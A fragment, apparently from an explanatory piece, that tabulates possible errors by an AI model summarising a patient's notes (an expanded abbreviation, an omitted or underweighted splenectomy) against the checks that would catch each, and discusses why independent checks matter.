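| "PE 2019" expanded to "pleural effusion" | Source passage, if the doctor reads it | The doctor sees the original abbreviation |
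| 2% risk of bleeding, based on the history alone | Conflict check and abstention rule | The display shows 2% and 8%, and staff ask about warfarin |
| No mention of the splenectomy | Fixed list of dangerous facts | The model has to search for it and quote "splenectomy 1998" |
| Splenectomy listed but given no weight | None during use | Only a test on edited notes, before deployment, can reveal it |

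Each check has to work on its own because the others may not catch an error it misses. With a temperature of 38.1°C, the patient's NEWS2 total would be 12 instead of 13. Both totals call for the same emergency response, so the score would not reveal the misreading.

The source passages for alcohol and "PE 2019" are the weakest protection in the table because they depend on a doctor reading them closely. When an abbreviation has several common meanings, the software could prevent the model from expanding it and have the doctor choose the meaning, which takes only a few seconds.
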